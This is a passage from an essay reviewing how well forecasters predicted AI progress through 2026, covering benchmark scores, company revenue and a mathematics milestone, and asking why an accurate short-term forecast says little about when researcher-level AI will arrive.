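| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
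| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| First AI solution to a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His main overestimate appears to be his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026. He was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

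He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the best model reached 72.6%. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong for forecasts one year ahead.

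### Why a good record is only weak evidence

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score by extending a curve, but predicting when researcher-level AI will arrive also requires deciding which point on the curve corresponds to a researcher. No past result has tested that decision. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same data and nearly the same doubling time, yet their median dates for an automated coder were two years apart. Most of that gap must come from other assumptions, and an accurate benchmark forecast wouldn't show whether those are right.

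Revenue has the advantage that customers are spending real money. The AI 2027 authors estimate that it has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. A company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI that writes excellent software but still needs people to choose its research questions.

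The record weakens the argument for late dates that relies on researchers' intuitions about which tasks are furthest away. The researchers who expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a major mathematics problem were wrong by 28 years, so their intuitions deserve little weight. The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights was also smaller than Todd had expected. AI research could bring a similar surprise, but research questions seldom have answers as easy to check as a proof.

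An accurate forecast also doesn't show that compute caused the progress. In March 2025 Todd correctly predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents would all keep producing gains. That prediction would have been just as accurate if most of the gains had come from one of them.

A year later, he considered four explanations for why Anthropic's Claude Mythos had made about six months' progress in two months on the company's own index. He found chance and an unusually big increase in training compute the most plausible. The evidence for the compute explanation was the model's price, which was about five times as high and suggested a much larger model. The other two explanations were AI's help with research and improvements in general agent skills. He couldn't rule out any of the four from the scores.

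AI 2027 now favors scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index over effective compute for presenting its model's results. One reason it gives is that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".
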